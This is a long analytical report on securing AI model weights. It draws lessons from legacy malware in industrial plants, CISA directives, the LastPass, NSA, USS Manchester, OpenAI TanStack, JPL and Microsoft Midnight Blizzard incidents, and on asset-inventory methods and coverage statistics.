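According to the BBC's *German nuclear plant hit by computer viruses*, RWE said that neither Conficker nor Ramnit had been able to activate, update itself or steal data, because the infected systems had no internet connection. Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure said that viruses often infected critical infrastructure but did little damage there. If RWE was right, the malware got in despite the isolation but could not send anything back. For an owner worried mainly about theft, stopping data from leaving matters more than keeping malware out, but isolation would not have helped against sabotage like Stuxnet's.

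Staff found the malware only during an overhaul of the plant. In a motion in the Bavarian parliament, the Greens asked why nobody had found it sooner and how long each computer had been infected (Magerl, Mütze and Steinberger, 2016, *Bericht über die IT-Sicherheit im AKW Gundremmingen*). These were reasonable questions, because staff have little reason to look for malware that cannot contact its makers or disrupt anything.

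### Old infections and new intruders

Ten years after the discovery at Gundremmingen, Conficker is still spreading. Carhart and Hoff report that many industrial companies are installing monitoring for the first time and finding infections that have been there for years. They consider companies with 10, 20 or 50 such infections typical of much of the world's industry. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, says in the same paper that Conficker has done more damage to industrial organisations than China, Russia and Iran combined.

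Neither claim comes with figures. Companies tend to call Dragos when they have a problem, so its responders see more infected systems than is typical. The responders describe less serious harm than Lee does. They say old worms use up memory and network capacity, which causes more crashes and delays as the equipment ages.

More seriously, capable attackers may exploit a network in this condition. The best recent evidence is *Sandworm Activity in Industrial Environments*, by Nozomi Networks, another company that sells monitoring to industry. Sandworm is a unit of Russian military intelligence that caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and some companies also blame it for the Polish attacks of December 2025. Nozomi reviewed about 5.5 million alerts from ten industrial customers in seven countries, covering July 2025 to January 2026. It attributed 29 events to Sandworm and traced the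 group's activity to 17 infected machines.

Those machines had all been producing serious alerts for 20 to 155 days before Sandworm appeared, with an average of 43 days. At the three customers where the activity spread most widely, the machines already showed signs of WannaCry and of the exploit it uses. At four other customers, intruders' remote-control tools were already active. The 17 machines went on to contact 923 others inside the customers' networks, and one of them tried to contact 405. Nozomi Networks concluded that Sandworm did not need new exploits because it could use systems that were already compromised.

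The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but incomplete. Nozomi does not report how many customers had the same old infections and never saw Sandworm. If old malware is as common as Carhart and Hoff believe, it would turn up in many victims' networks by coincidence. The analysts also identified Sandworm by matching alerts to known signs of its tools, which does not show how the group got in.

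The finding about warnings is stronger. The customers had at least 20 days' notice that something was wrong with each machine, and according to Nozomi nobody investigated. Investigating the old malware would probably have led staff to the machines that Sandworm later used. After the first detection, Sandworm's activity grew in at least one respect at all ten customers, though Nozomi does not know whether the group realised it had been noticed.

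### The US order to remove unsupported devices

In February 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to get rid of legacy edge devices under CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02. Edge devices are the equipment at a network's boundary that outsiders can reach. They include firewalls, routers, switches and wireless access points, according to HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security*. The deadlines run from 5 February 2026, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape With Sweeping Mandate* lists them as follows.

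| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Move devices running unsupported software to a supported version where one exists, unless this would hinder a critical function. |
| 3 months (May 2026) | Report which devices they have from CISA's list of high-risk unsupported products. |
| 12 months (February 2027) | Remove devices on the list that have lost support. Extend the inventory to all unsupported edge devices and those about to lose support. |
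| 18 months (August 2027) | Remove all the other unsupported edge devices they have identified. |
| 24 months (February 2028) | Have a permanent process for finding such devices and removing them before support ends. |

The directive also applies to network hardware that contractors manage for an agency and to services they host on its behalf. It does not apply to military networks, to cloud services bought through the government's approved marketplace or to operational technology. The exemption for operational technology would probably cover the chipmaking tools at TSMC, the fuel-handling system at Gundremmingen and the terminal at the water utility, even if a federal agency owned them.

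CISA and its partners urge other organisations to follow the same guidance, but the directive does not bind private companies, including AI developers. The timetable also suggests that replacing old devices is slow even for firewalls, which are much easier to replace than a refinery's control system. Agencies have 18 months to finish removing unsupported edge devices and two years to set up a reliable way of finding them.

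### What AI changes

A patch protects the devices that receive it, but it also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the program's old and new versions. Defenders have until somebody builds a working attack to install the patch. The Slammer worm appeared six months after the patch for the flaw it used, and WannaCry appeared about two months after its patch. AI systems that can read code and write exploits shorten the time between a patch and an attack.

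In June 2026, CISA (2026) warned that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders even less time between the release of a patch and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. The bulletin gives no figures, but it announced a directive, BOD 26-04, that requires federal agencies to rank flaws by whether the public internet can reach the device, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* describes a new three-day window for fixes.

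Many industrial plants could not meet such a deadline. A plant that stops for maintenance every six months will wait three months on average to install a new patch, and nearly six if the patch comes out just after a restart. The plant had a reasonable chance of patching first when attackers also needed months, but if they need only days, it is exposed for almost the whole wait.

AI also makes it easier to find long-standing flaws in old code. Once attackers find such a flaw, they may be able to use it for a very long time. The Conficker worm, for example, still spreads through a flaw that is 18 years old. The maker of a supported product can repair a flaw once someone reports it, but if the product is no longer supported, the discovery helps attackers far more than owners, who can only restrict the device or replace it. Obscurity may also protect rare equipment less than it used to. A human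 expert might not think an unusual controller is worth weeks of study, but an attacker with an AI system can study it with much less effort.

Defenders have the same AI tools as attackers and are in some ways better placed to use them. A manufacturer can search its own source code for flaws before a product goes on sale, while an attacker often has only the finished program. The manufacturer can also use AI to draft and test fixes. An owner can use AI to check the devices on a network against lists of known flaws and decide which to deal with first. Over time, this could leave supported products with fewer flaws.

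These benefits depend on somebody installing the repairs. AI can help people find flaws and write patches faster, but it does much less to shorten a manufacturer's approval process or bring forward a plant's next shutdown. More discoveries also mean more patches to install. CISA linked its June directive to AI's effect on both the number of flaws people are finding and the time left to fix them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. So AI will probably help most with devices that have an active manufacturer and an owner who can restart them at short notice, and legacy devices will fall further behind.

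### Whether to patch everything at once

As attacks get faster, there is a good argument for patching everything immediately. Nobody knows which flaw attackers will use next, and later employees may not know about the exceptions. Immediate patching is close to the right policy for ordinary office computers, which can usually restart overnight.

Fixing every flaw immediately does not work as a general rule. CISA's June directive tells agencies to put off low-risk flaws so they can deal with dangerous ones quickly. In operational technology, a hasty repair can do more damage than the malware. Carhart and Hoff describe computers that had run for years with a stable infection and then failed when responders tried to clean them. Other responders disrupted delicate equipment by scanning the network, or caused unexpected behaviour in the plant by installing antivirus software without the manufacturer's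 approval. The infection itself had not caused a serious incident in any of these cases.

They recommend choosing between three options. Immediate clean-up suits an infection that is already doing harm or that a skilled group may be exploiting, and sometimes a regulator's deadline requires it. Even then, staff first have to find out how the malware spreads and get approval for the work.

For most stable infections, Carhart and Hoff prefer a planned project, timed for a shutdown, in which staff also install whatever patches the manufacturer allows. The project may stall, leaving the company aware of the infection but no longer acting on it. Carhart and Hoff consider this potentially worse than a deliberate decision to leave the infection alone.

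The remaining option, informed deferral, is to deliberately leave the infection in place and formally accept the risk. This can be reasonable if a repair is more likely to break the machine than the malware is, or if the company will soon replace the machine anyway. Carhart and Hoff say the company has to record who made the decision and why, have people monitor the network, and agree in advance what would make it act. They want the company's operational and executive leaders to decide, with advice from security staff, because security staff rarely understand the industrial process well enough to judge what a shutdown would do.

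The three options are for machines that already have malware, but an owner can apply much the same reasoning to a machine that only lacks a patch. The record separates an accepted risk from a neglected one. If two identical controllers have the same unpatched flaw, but only one has a file that explains the decision and names the person who watches that controller, the other is much more likely to be forgotten.

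Deferring a fix is safe only if someone monitors the device and acts on the alerts. Nozomi's customers had monitoring, but nobody followed up on weeks of serious alerts. A company may also accept a flaw because it judges the flaw hard to exploit, but AI can now make that judgement out of date within months. Carhart and Hoff advise companies to revisit their decisions as threats change, and a fixed review date would make this harder to forget.

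The risk an owner should accept also depends on what the device can reach. Carhart and Hoff mostly weigh an infection against the danger of losing control of a physical process. Restarting a server that can reach model weights usually carries no such danger. It may interrupt an expensive training run, but nobody can undo a theft of the weights. An AI developer would therefore have little excuse for leaving that server unpatched. It might have a better excuse for not patching a controller that keeps a data centre cool, provided the controller has no path to the weights.

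## Personal and unapproved devices

A company can patch or restrict only the devices it controls. It usually doesn't control an engineer's home computer, even if the engineer uses it to log in to work systems.

### Who can see and update the device

A managed device is one that the organisation's administrators can inspect and change remotely. They can see which programs it runs, install updates, and erase the organisation's data if the device is stolen. They can do little or none of this on a personal device unless its owner has registered it with the organisation. An unapproved device is one that somebody uses for work, or connects at work, without permission. It may be a personal device or one that a team bought with its employer's money without telling anyone.

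Control matters more here than who paid. In 2022 LastPass, a company that sells a password manager, let employees read work email on their own phones if they registered the phones with its management software, which could erase company data from them. LastPass therefore had more control over those phones than a company has over a laptop that it bought and never registered. These details come from the ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), the fullest account of a breach at the company that year. (The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, is Britain's data protection regulator.)

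A personal or unapproved device can undermine an isolated network by opening a new connection to it. Intruders got into a NASA network this way, through an unauthorised Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. A device can also do harm by holding a password, a key or a copy of data that should stay inside the network. It may never connect to the network itself, so a search for unrecorded connections would miss it.

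### LastPass

The LastPass breach is probably the closest public parallel to the theft of model weights. LastPass had encrypted valuable data and given the most sensitive key to only four engineers. An intruder got the key by breaking into one engineer's home computer.

LastPass, a password manager, stores each customer's passwords in an encrypted file called a vault. It backed up its customer database, including the vaults, to Amazon's cloud storage. Anyone who wanted to download and read the backup needed an access key for the storage and an encryption key for the data. LastPass kept the encryption key among its source code in scrambled form, and four engineers kept the key that unscrambled it in their work vaults.

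On 11 August 2022, an automatic alert led LastPass to a software developer's company laptop, which an intruder had used to copy 14 of about 200 source code repositories, including the encrypted key. LastPass thought the key was still safe because the means of decrypting it was kept elsewhere. The next day, someone broke into the home desktop computer of one of the four engineers. The ICO could not confirm that the same attacker was behind both intrusions.

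The attacker got into the home computer through a flaw in Plex, a program for streaming films and music that the engineer used only privately. Plex had fixed the flaw on 7 May 2020, 27 months before the break-in, but the engineer had never installed the update. By March 2023 the fix was "roughly 75 versions ago", Plex told The Hacker News (*Lastpass Data Breach*, 2023).

The intruder installed a program that recorded the engineer's typing and used it to get the master password to the vault. LastPass also required a second login check, but the intruder got past it with a stolen file that marked the computer as trusted. Like many LastPass employees, the engineer had linked a personal vault to the work one, so one password opened both.

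LastPass changed its storage access keys between 16 and 18 August. This apparently didn't help, because the intruder could still open the engineer's work vault and copied its contents on 20 August. The downloads from the backup continued until 22 September. Amazon's monitoring raised an alert on 15 October, but it went to a mailing list that was almost entirely staff at LastPass's former sister business. As at Davis-Besse, the warning did not reach the people who needed it, and LastPass's security team heard about it 18 days later.

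The intruder took the email addresses of 1.6 million people in Britain alone and the vaults of 1.2 million. The passwords in the vaults were encrypted with keys that LastPass never held, and the ICO found no evidence that anyone had decrypted them. Model weights would normally lack this protection, because the developer must hold every key itself to decrypt the weights and run the model.

In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, LastPass explained the attack on a home computer by saying that the attacker had targeted one of the four engineers because of the security controls protecting its data centres. Strong protection there had made the people with keys a more attractive target. LastPass allowed remote access to its internal network only from company laptops, but this rule did not cover the keys, because employees could open their work vaults in a web browser on any computer.

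LastPass's chief executive, Toubba (2023), wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that no defect in a LastPass product had caused either intrusion and that the attacker had exploited "vulnerable third-party software". The blog post *LastPass breach update* (2023) accused the company of shifting blame and asked what kind of policy let an employee reach such critical data from a home computer. The ICO largely agreed with this criticism. It held LastPass responsible for allowing this access and for letting staff link their vaults, and fined it £1.2 million.

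The critics have the better argument. An update to Plex would have closed this route, but a capable attacker with only four people to target might well have found another flaw on one of their home computers. Blocking access to work vaults from home computers would have protected against many such flaws at once. The ICO accepted that this would have reduced the risk without eliminating it, since the developer's laptop in the earlier intrusion belonged to the company. Investigators never found out how the attacker got into that laptop.

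### A warship and a home office

In April 2023 the American warship USS Manchester left San Diego for the western Pacific with an unauthorised satellite dish on its exterior. The US Navy restricts internet access at sea to save bandwidth for operations and to protect ships from attack, as ABC News explains in *Navy officer demoted after installing unauthorized satellite dish on warship*. The ship's senior enlisted leader, Grisel Marrero, had arranged with other chief petty officers to buy a $2,800 Starlink terminal. Navy Times, which obtained records of the Navy's investigation, reported in *How Navy chiefs conspired to get themselves illegal warship Wi-Fi* (2024) that more than 15 chiefs joined in. They used the connection to text home, check sports scores and stream films.

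Rumours reached the commanding officer in May. She and her deputies searched the ship three times by August, but only on the inside. Marrero repeatedly denied that the network existed, gave it a name that resembled a wireless printer's, and removed a comment about it from the commander's suggestion box. A civilian noticed the dish on 18 August while installing an approved satellite system.

The Navy's investigator called the network a serious risk to the mission and to information security. The published accounts report no compromise, and they don't say that anyone connected the dish to the ship's own computer systems. But the Navy had not released the whole file to Navy Times, so the absence of a reported compromise is only weak evidence that none occurred. Marrero came from naval intelligence and had a master's degree with a concentration in information security, so lack of training does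 not explain the episode.

From 2010 to March 2015, Nghia Pho took home top-secret material from the US National Security Agency (NSA), on paper and in digital form, even though he had received training and signed non-disclosure agreements. He was a developer in the part of the agency that gathers intelligence from foreign computer systems. In September 2018 a judge sentenced him to 66 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison* quotes the prosecutor as saying that Pho's actions had forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives, at great cost.

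The department's announcement does not mention a theft from Pho's computer. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018) reports that Russian state-sponsored hackers took NSA hacking tools from the computer after Pho installed what appeared to be a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. Even without proof of theft, the NSA could hardly keep relying on secrets that had been kept in a private house for years. According to the security company Sophos, Pho may have had no malicious intent.

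An AI developer could face the same uncertainty if it found a copy of its weights on an employee's home computer. It could delete the copy but might never learn whether someone else had already copied the weights.

### Staff machines at AI developers

There is little public evidence about what AI researchers keep on their own machines. Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, but she gave no figures or company names. She also estimated that most leading developers had roughly reached SL2 on RAND's scale and were working towards SL3, while some were well below that. These judgements were informal and are now 18 months old.

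A thief would need no further key or connection to get the model from a laptop that holds its weights, which makes the laptop more like Pho's home computer than the LastPass engineer's. A limit on how fast data can leave a data centre would not protect a copy that has already left. Two terabytes fit on a single laptop drive, and many research models are much smaller than that.

Weights can also end up on other companies' machines. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who propose stricter security for AI research, cite reporting on the January 2024 Mistral leak. The reporting suggests that Mistral had shared the full model with a few companies and that an employee of one of them leaked it. If so, controls on Mistral's own employees' laptops would not have prevented the leak.

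In May 2026, attackers hid malware in TanStack, a widely used collection of free software components, as part of a larger campaign. The malware reached two employee devices at OpenAI, which The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* identifies as corporate laptops. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers got into some of the source code repositories that the two employees could access and took a limited number of credentials.

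OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, and it did not mention model weights. But the affected code repositories contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company replaced the certificates, and Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps.

The two laptops did not have OpenAI's latest protections. After an earlier incident, the company had begun rolling out settings that, among other things, make a computer wait before accepting a newly released software component, but it had not finished when the attack came. OpenAI said the new settings would have prevented the download. The company owned the laptops, but it also had to get the protections onto every one of them.

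The LastPass engineer had failed to install an old update, whereas a new component was installed on the OpenAI laptops too soon. Installing everything immediately would have helped in the first case but could have made the second worse. Administrators of managed devices can install security fixes quickly and delay unfamiliar components. An engineer looking after a home computer is unlikely to do this consistently.

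### Bans, managed devices and secure rooms

Making a ban on personal devices workable costs money, because employees need other devices to use. LastPass now forbids business activity on personal devices, with narrow exceptions, and has given every employee a company phone, a rollout it finished at the end of December 2024, more than two years after the breach. For researchers, the main drawback of a ban is inconvenience. Someone who wants to check on a training run on a Sunday evening has to have the work laptop at hand.

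A ban that relies on people obeying it can fail completely, as it did with Pho and on the Manchester. A developer can instead set up its systems to accept logins only from managed devices. At LastPass, this would have made it much harder for the intruder to use the stolen password from another computer.

Researchers have less freedom on managed devices, because administrators have to decide which programs to allow. LastPass, for example, now blocks websites and applications that it has not approved for business use. Such restrictions would probably burden AI researchers more than accountants, because AI researchers often try out new software. Slow approval might delay an experiment by days. Managed devices also still carry some risk, since attackers got into company laptops at both LastPass and OpenAI.

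Volkov and colleagues suggest a stricter kind of managed device for work on the most advanced models. The laptop would do little except identify its user and connect to the company's research systems. It would have no working USB ports, printer output or external display, so a researcher could read the screen and type but could not copy a file. A thief who photographed the weights from the screen as text, at 5,000 characters a second, would need more than twelve years to capture two terabytes. A short piece of code containing a valuable research idea would take one photograph, so the laptop protects weights much better than it protects know-how.

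A secure room also guards against cameras. Governments call such rooms sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Visitors hand in their phones and belongings, armed guards control the entrance, and staff regularly check for devices left behind. The walls block sound and radio signals. Volkov and colleagues propose these rooms mainly for outside auditors, who need full access to a model to examine it properly but might leak a copy. The draft SL5 standard has its own rules for facilities.

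Strict security could slow research greatly, but nobody seems to know by how much. Volkov and colleagues ask whether working in a secure room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 percent, or by a factor of two or ten, and leave the question open. They believe the rooms could still be worth the money in cities with many AI researchers. Thiergart is more doubtful about applying government practice to a whole company. She said strict compartments, in which employees know only what their own task requires, would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that leading engineers do not want to move to remote data centres.

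A developer can apply different measures to different employees. Four LastPass employees had access to the company's most sensitive keys, and the ICO said LastPass should have restricted them to company devices even if it did not restrict everyone. An AI developer could similarly require locked-down laptops or a secure room for work that needs direct access to the weights, and ordinary managed laptops for other work. This works only if few people need that access. Researchers who study a model's inner workings often need it, so they would bear much of the burden.

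### Whether bans drive the behaviour out of sight

Some people object that strict bans make security worse, because employees who need a forbidden tool will use it secretly. The Manchester case offers some support for this. The chiefs wanted ordinary internet access, which the Navy restricted, and they went to great lengths to hide what they had done. Employees who fear punishment also have a reason not to report mistakes. An officer on the ship who learned about the dish waited six days before telling the commander.

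A company that lifts a ban may learn more about what its employees do, but it learns little about their devices unless it also manages them. LastPass allowed its engineers to open their work vaults at home, yet it had no way of knowing that one of their computers was running a program with a two-year-old flaw.

The better response to the objection is to offer an approved alternative that is nearly as convenient, as the Navy has been doing. *NIWC Atlantic Delivers Next-Gen Wi-Fi, Boosting Morale for Military Sealift Command Mariners* (Sekerak, 2025) describes an approved satellite system for the crew of a support ship. Approved access has drawbacks too. *Is carrier Wi-Fi distracting sailors?* (Seck, 2025) reports that an investigation into a jet accident on an aircraft carrier found that readily available Wi-Fi was reducing crews' commitment to professional excellence.

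An approved alternative will not satisfy everyone. The chiefs on the Manchester knew that installing the approved system might expose their dish, but they decided to leave it up. They had also kept the network from the rest of the crew, so the investigator doubted Marrero's claim that it was for morale. Some people will break a reasonable rule for their own comfort, so the organisation still has to look for forbidden devices.

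A lab also needs a way for employees to report unapproved devices without going through the person responsible for them. Several sailors on the Manchester tried to report the network, but some of them went to Marrero. The network, disguised as a printer, also appeared on the devices of the two officers who searched the ship in July, but neither asked about it. The ship had no wireless printers for general use, so the officers could have seen from a list of its equipment that something was wrong.

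## Asset inventories and what they miss

An equipment list like the one that would have helped on the Manchester is called an asset inventory. It records what is on a network, where each item is, what it runs and who is responsible for it. *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), guidance for industrial plants that CISA wrote with eight other agencies, defines it as an "organized, regularly updated list" of systems, hardware and software. Keeping the list current is the hard part, because every new server, departing employee and weekend repair makes it a little less accurate.

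### How to build an inventory

Most organisations can start an inventory from their purchase records. These show what they bought and when, but not whether a device is still plugged in or which building it is in. They also leave out anything that arrived by another route, such as an employee's own router, a contractor's modem or a cheap computer claimed on expenses.

Staff can check what is on the network now with an active scan, in which a program sends a message to every address in a range and records which ones answer. The scan misses devices that are switched off, ignore such messages or sit behind a firewall, as well as any network that nobody thought to scan. CISA's *BOD 23-01*, a set of answers to federal agencies' questions about an inventory directive, says that trying every address is feasible only on smaller networks that use IPv4, the older system of internet addresses. A single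 standard subnetwork under the newer system, IPv6, has about 18 billion billion addresses. Scanning it at a million addresses a second would take more than 500,000 years.

Passive monitoring works on networks of any size. A sensor copies the traffic at one point, and software lists every device that sends or receives any of it. This avoids the disruption that active scans sometimes cause to delicate equipment, but it misses devices that are silent or whose traffic doesn't pass a sensor. At the Polish heating plant, a sensor on the wired network would probably have detected the controller but not the traffic through its mobile modem.

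The most detailed information comes from agents, small programs (unrelated to AI agents) that run on a machine and report its software, updates and users. Someone has to install them, so they mostly run on machines that the organisation already knows about. Many printers, cameras and industrial controllers cannot run them. CISA points out that a machine can also drop out of the management system after a period of inactivity. Staff then have to discover it again.

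Two other methods fill some of the gaps. For rented cloud computers, staff can get a list through the provider's software interface. This is one of the discovery methods in a CISA passage quoted by WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for American water utilities. The list covers only the cloud accounts that staff know to ask about. Staff can also inspect the site in person and may find a switched-off computer or a stray cable, but, as on the Manchester, only in the places they think to search.

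Every method has gaps, so staff have to compare the resulting lists and explain each difference. A server that appears in the purchase records but in no scan may be in storage, stolen or on a network that nobody is scanning. Scans may also find a device with no purchase record, which may belong to an employee or an intruder. Some differences are only clerical. Open Security Architecture, a site that republishes security standards with commentary, notes that a device with both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address can appear as two devices.

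Each entry also needs a named owner who can explain what the device is for and periodically confirm that the organisation still needs it. When the owner leaves, somebody has to take the entry over. CISA and its partners rank the fields that a plant should record. They put the responsible department or owner in the middle group, below 14 other fields such as network address, physical location and user accounts, and they rank a device's main means of communication, such as cable, mobile or satellite, lower still. That order suits a plant matching its equipment against lists of known flaws, but an organisation looking for forgotten devices and uncounted connections should probably move both fields to the top.

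### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2018

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) runs the Mars rovers and other deep-space missions. The California Institute of Technology manages JPL under contract and chooses its security measures. In April 2018, JPL discovered an intruder who had been on its network for about ten months. The fullest public account is a 2019 audit by NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, titled *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory*.

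The attacker used an outside user's account and got onto the network by targeting an unauthorised Raspberry Pi. From there the attacker reached two of JPL's three main networks and took 23 files totalling about 500 megabytes. Two of the files held Mars Science Laboratory information restricted under American arms-export rules. The Johnson Space Center, which handles human spaceflight, disconnected from JPL's gateway in May because its security staff feared that the attackers could reach crewed missions. It reconnected in November, but in March 2019 it still did not trust all the communications data it had once used.

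JPL's rules required staff to list in a central database every device that could join a network, and allowed only registered and approved equipment on the internal network. But eight of the eleven administrators responsible for the systems that auditors examined kept separate spreadsheets and periodically copied entries into the database. One told the auditors that the database's update function sometimes failed and that he later forgot to enter the device.

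The auditors picked 13 systems and tried to trace them in JPL's records. Four had no proper entry in the registry of applications that outsiders can reach. JPL then created a record for one, corrected the records of two and removed outside access to the fourth. These cases show that an inventory can fail through wrong entries as well as missing ones. Because the auditors chose the 13 by judgement, four in 13 is not an estimate of the error rate across JPL's 26,714 computer systems.

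JPL also scanned its whole network for vulnerabilities at least once a month. If the Raspberry Pi was connected for the whole ten months, about ten scans could have found it. But a scan shows only that a device exists, and staff need a reliable list of devices to tell that it doesn't belong. If many legitimate devices are missing from that list, another unlisted one hardly stands out.

The poor inventory was one of several failures. JPL had not properly divided the gateway that its outside partners used, so the attacker could move from there to systems meant for others. One of the four compromised systems lacked a patch for a known flaw, and the NASA Office of Inspector General traced the loss of the 23 files to that missing patch. A better inventory might have exposed the Raspberry Pi within weeks, but the attacker also had a working account and might have found another way in.

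The auditors found a similar problem with the waivers that JPL administrators could request when they could not fix a flaw within six months. These waivers had no expiry date. In October 2018, 153 were open, and 54 of them belonged to employees who had since left. The auditors thought the reasons for those 54 had probably been lost. JPL's rules required an annual review of every waiver, but none of the administrators' representatives for the 13 systems could confirm that a review had taken place.

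Five hundred megabytes is tiny compared with a large model's weights. But in an earlier intrusion, in 2011, attackers took 87 gigabytes from JPL in the two weeks before anyone noticed. At that rate, an intruder who stayed for ten months could remove nearly two terabytes. A transfer that large would give defenders many more chances to notice it, if someone was monitoring outbound traffic.

### Accounts, keys and other assets without hardware

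An inventory that lists only physical equipment leaves out many of the things that give access to data, such as user accounts and keys, which are long secret codes that programs use to log in. Both can work from anywhere until somebody cancels them. The LastPass intruder needed two keys and an engineer's password, but did not need any of the hardware in LastPass's own data centres.

A virtual machine is a computer simulated by software, and one physical server can run dozens of them. Staff can create one in minutes without buying anything, so it won't appear in purchase records. Scans may also miss it, because virtual machines are invisible to the network when not in use, according to STIG Viewer, a site that republishes US government security rules. A virtual machine that has been idle for a year has usually missed a year of patches, so it still has the old flaws when somebody restarts it.

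Cloud environments can hold all of these at once. Microsoft's cloud services give each customer a separate environment, called a tenant, with its own users, applications and settings. Microsoft has many tenants of its own, including some for testing, and Russia's foreign intelligence service broke in through one of them.

In late November 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant, according to Microsoft (2024). Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024. By then the group had read the email of some senior leaders and of employees in the security and legal departments, and had taken some messages and attachments. The group was at first looking for what Microsoft knew about it. Microsoft said that month that it had no evidence that the group had accessed its AI systems.

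Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) explains how a group got from a test tenant to the email of the chief executive's colleagues. The group used a test account that did not require a second login check, and through it found an old test application with wide permissions in the company's main corporate environment. An engineer had presumably granted those permissions for a test, and nobody had removed them. The group then used the application to access mailboxes.

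Microsoft calls the account and the application "legacy" and does not discuss whether anyone was still tracking them, but they were plainly not held to the rules for newer ones. It said that if the same team set up the tenant today, mandatory policy would turn on the second login check. That policy covered new tenants, but somebody still had to find the old ones and bring them up to the same standard.

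Microsoft had removed 6.3 million tenants by April 2025, according to its *Securing our future* (2025), a progress report on the security programme it launched shortly before the breach. If just one in a million of those tenants had contained an application with access to the corporate network, attackers would have had six more ways into the network. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that the company has shut down 1.4 million unused applications. These are Microsoft's own figures, and the company does not say how many of the removed items were dangerous. But they show how many unused accounts and environments can accumulate even at a company that sells security products and employs thousands of security staff.

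No search for unknown hardware would have found the test account, because no unknown hardware was involved. The danger came from the application's permissions, so a useful inventory of accounts has to record what each account can reach. As with the Polish controller, a record of the application's purpose would not have shown what it could reach.

### Why 99 percent may not be enough

Microsoft reported in 2025 that it had inventoried more than 99 percent of its network assets. The number of devices missing from the inventory matters more to an attacker than the percentage covered.

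Suppose a company has 10,000 devices and has listed 99 percent of them, leaving 100 unlisted. If each unlisted device has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use, the chance that all 100 are free of such flaws is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is therefore about 63 percent.

| Share of devices listed | Unlisted devices | Chance of at least one opening |
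|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 63% |
| 99.5% | 50 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 1% |

The same percentage of inventory coverage carries more risk on a bigger network. If an inventory listed 99 percent of the systems on a network the size of JPL's, about 267 would be unlisted, and the chance that at least one of them provided an opening would be 93 percent.

The calculation assumes that the devices are independent, meaning that a flaw in one does not make a flaw in another more or less likely. Real devices often share flaws. If all 100 were the same model of camera with the same software, they would probably all be safe or all be exploitable. The chance of an opening would then be only 1 percent, but an attacker who found one could exploit all 100 cameras. Most networks fall between full independence and this case.

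The 1 percent figure is also a guess, and it may be too low for devices that nobody patches. If the chance were 5 percent per device, just ten unlisted devices would give a 40 percent chance of at least one opening. Even with an opening, the attacker still has to find the device and get from it to something valuable.

To know that it has listed 99 percent of its devices, a company must estimate how many it has missed, because it cannot count devices it has not found. Ecologists estimate fish populations by catching some fish, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. A company can similarly make two separate counts of its network and check how many devices appear in both.

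**Illustration 2: estimating what both counts missed.** Suppose an active scan finds 900 devices, a physical inspection finds 850, and 800 appear in both. Together they have found 900 + 850 − 800 = 950 different devices. The scan found 800 of the 850 devices that the inspection found, or about 94 percent. If the scan found the same share of all devices, the total is 900 × 850 ÷ 800, or about 956, so both counts missed about six devices.

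This estimate works only if the two counts are independent, meaning that inspectors are no more likely to miss a device the scan missed than any other device. Often the counts are not independent. Suppose another 50 devices sit in a locked room that the inspectors did not enter, on a separate network that the scan did not cover. Neither count includes them, so the estimate stays at 956 while the true total is 1,006. Both counts are likely to miss deliberately hidden devices in the same way.

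Errors can also raise the estimate. If clerks fail to match 20 of the 800 shared devices because those devices have different names on the two lists, the overlap falls to 780 and the estimate rises to about 981. Staff would then waste time looking for devices that do not exist.

Once the matching is clean, the result is best treated as a rough minimum. It is most informative when the two methods miss devices for different reasons. Two scans from the same point on the network would find almost the same devices, so comparing them would add very little information. Comparing a scan with a walk through the building is more useful because they are less likely to miss the same devices.

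### What official rules ask for

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020, last revised in August 2025) is the US government's main catalogue of security measures. Its inventory requirement, CM-8, applies to a defined system, such as a payroll service or a research cluster. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, reproduces the current text in *Configuration Management*. The inventory must accurately reflect the system, include all its components, count nothing twice and be detailed enough for tracking. The organisation decides what else to record and how often to review the list.

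CM-8 therefore requires a complete inventory but lets the organisation decide how often to review it, so a yearly review would comply. An older explanatory passage on STIG Viewer sets a lower standard for components that are hard to monitor, whose inventory should be as complete "as is deemed reasonable".

Two related requirements bear more directly on theft. One is an addition to CM-8, reproduced in SPARTA's *CM-8(3)*, an entry in a security catalogue for spacecraft. It requires organisations to detect unauthorised components automatically, then cut them off, isolate them or notify someone. The other, CM-12, requires organisations to record where specified information is, which components store and process it, and who has access to those components, and to update the record when the information moves. An AI developer could apply CM-12 to every copy of its model weights.

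CISA's Binding Operational Directive 23-01, announced in October 2022, required federal civilian agencies to search for devices every 7 days and begin a vulnerability scan every 14, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. A scan of a large network may take longer than two weeks, so CISA told agencies to start the next one on time even if the last was unfinished. On the weekly schedule, JPL would have had more than 40 chances in ten months to find its Raspberry Pi.

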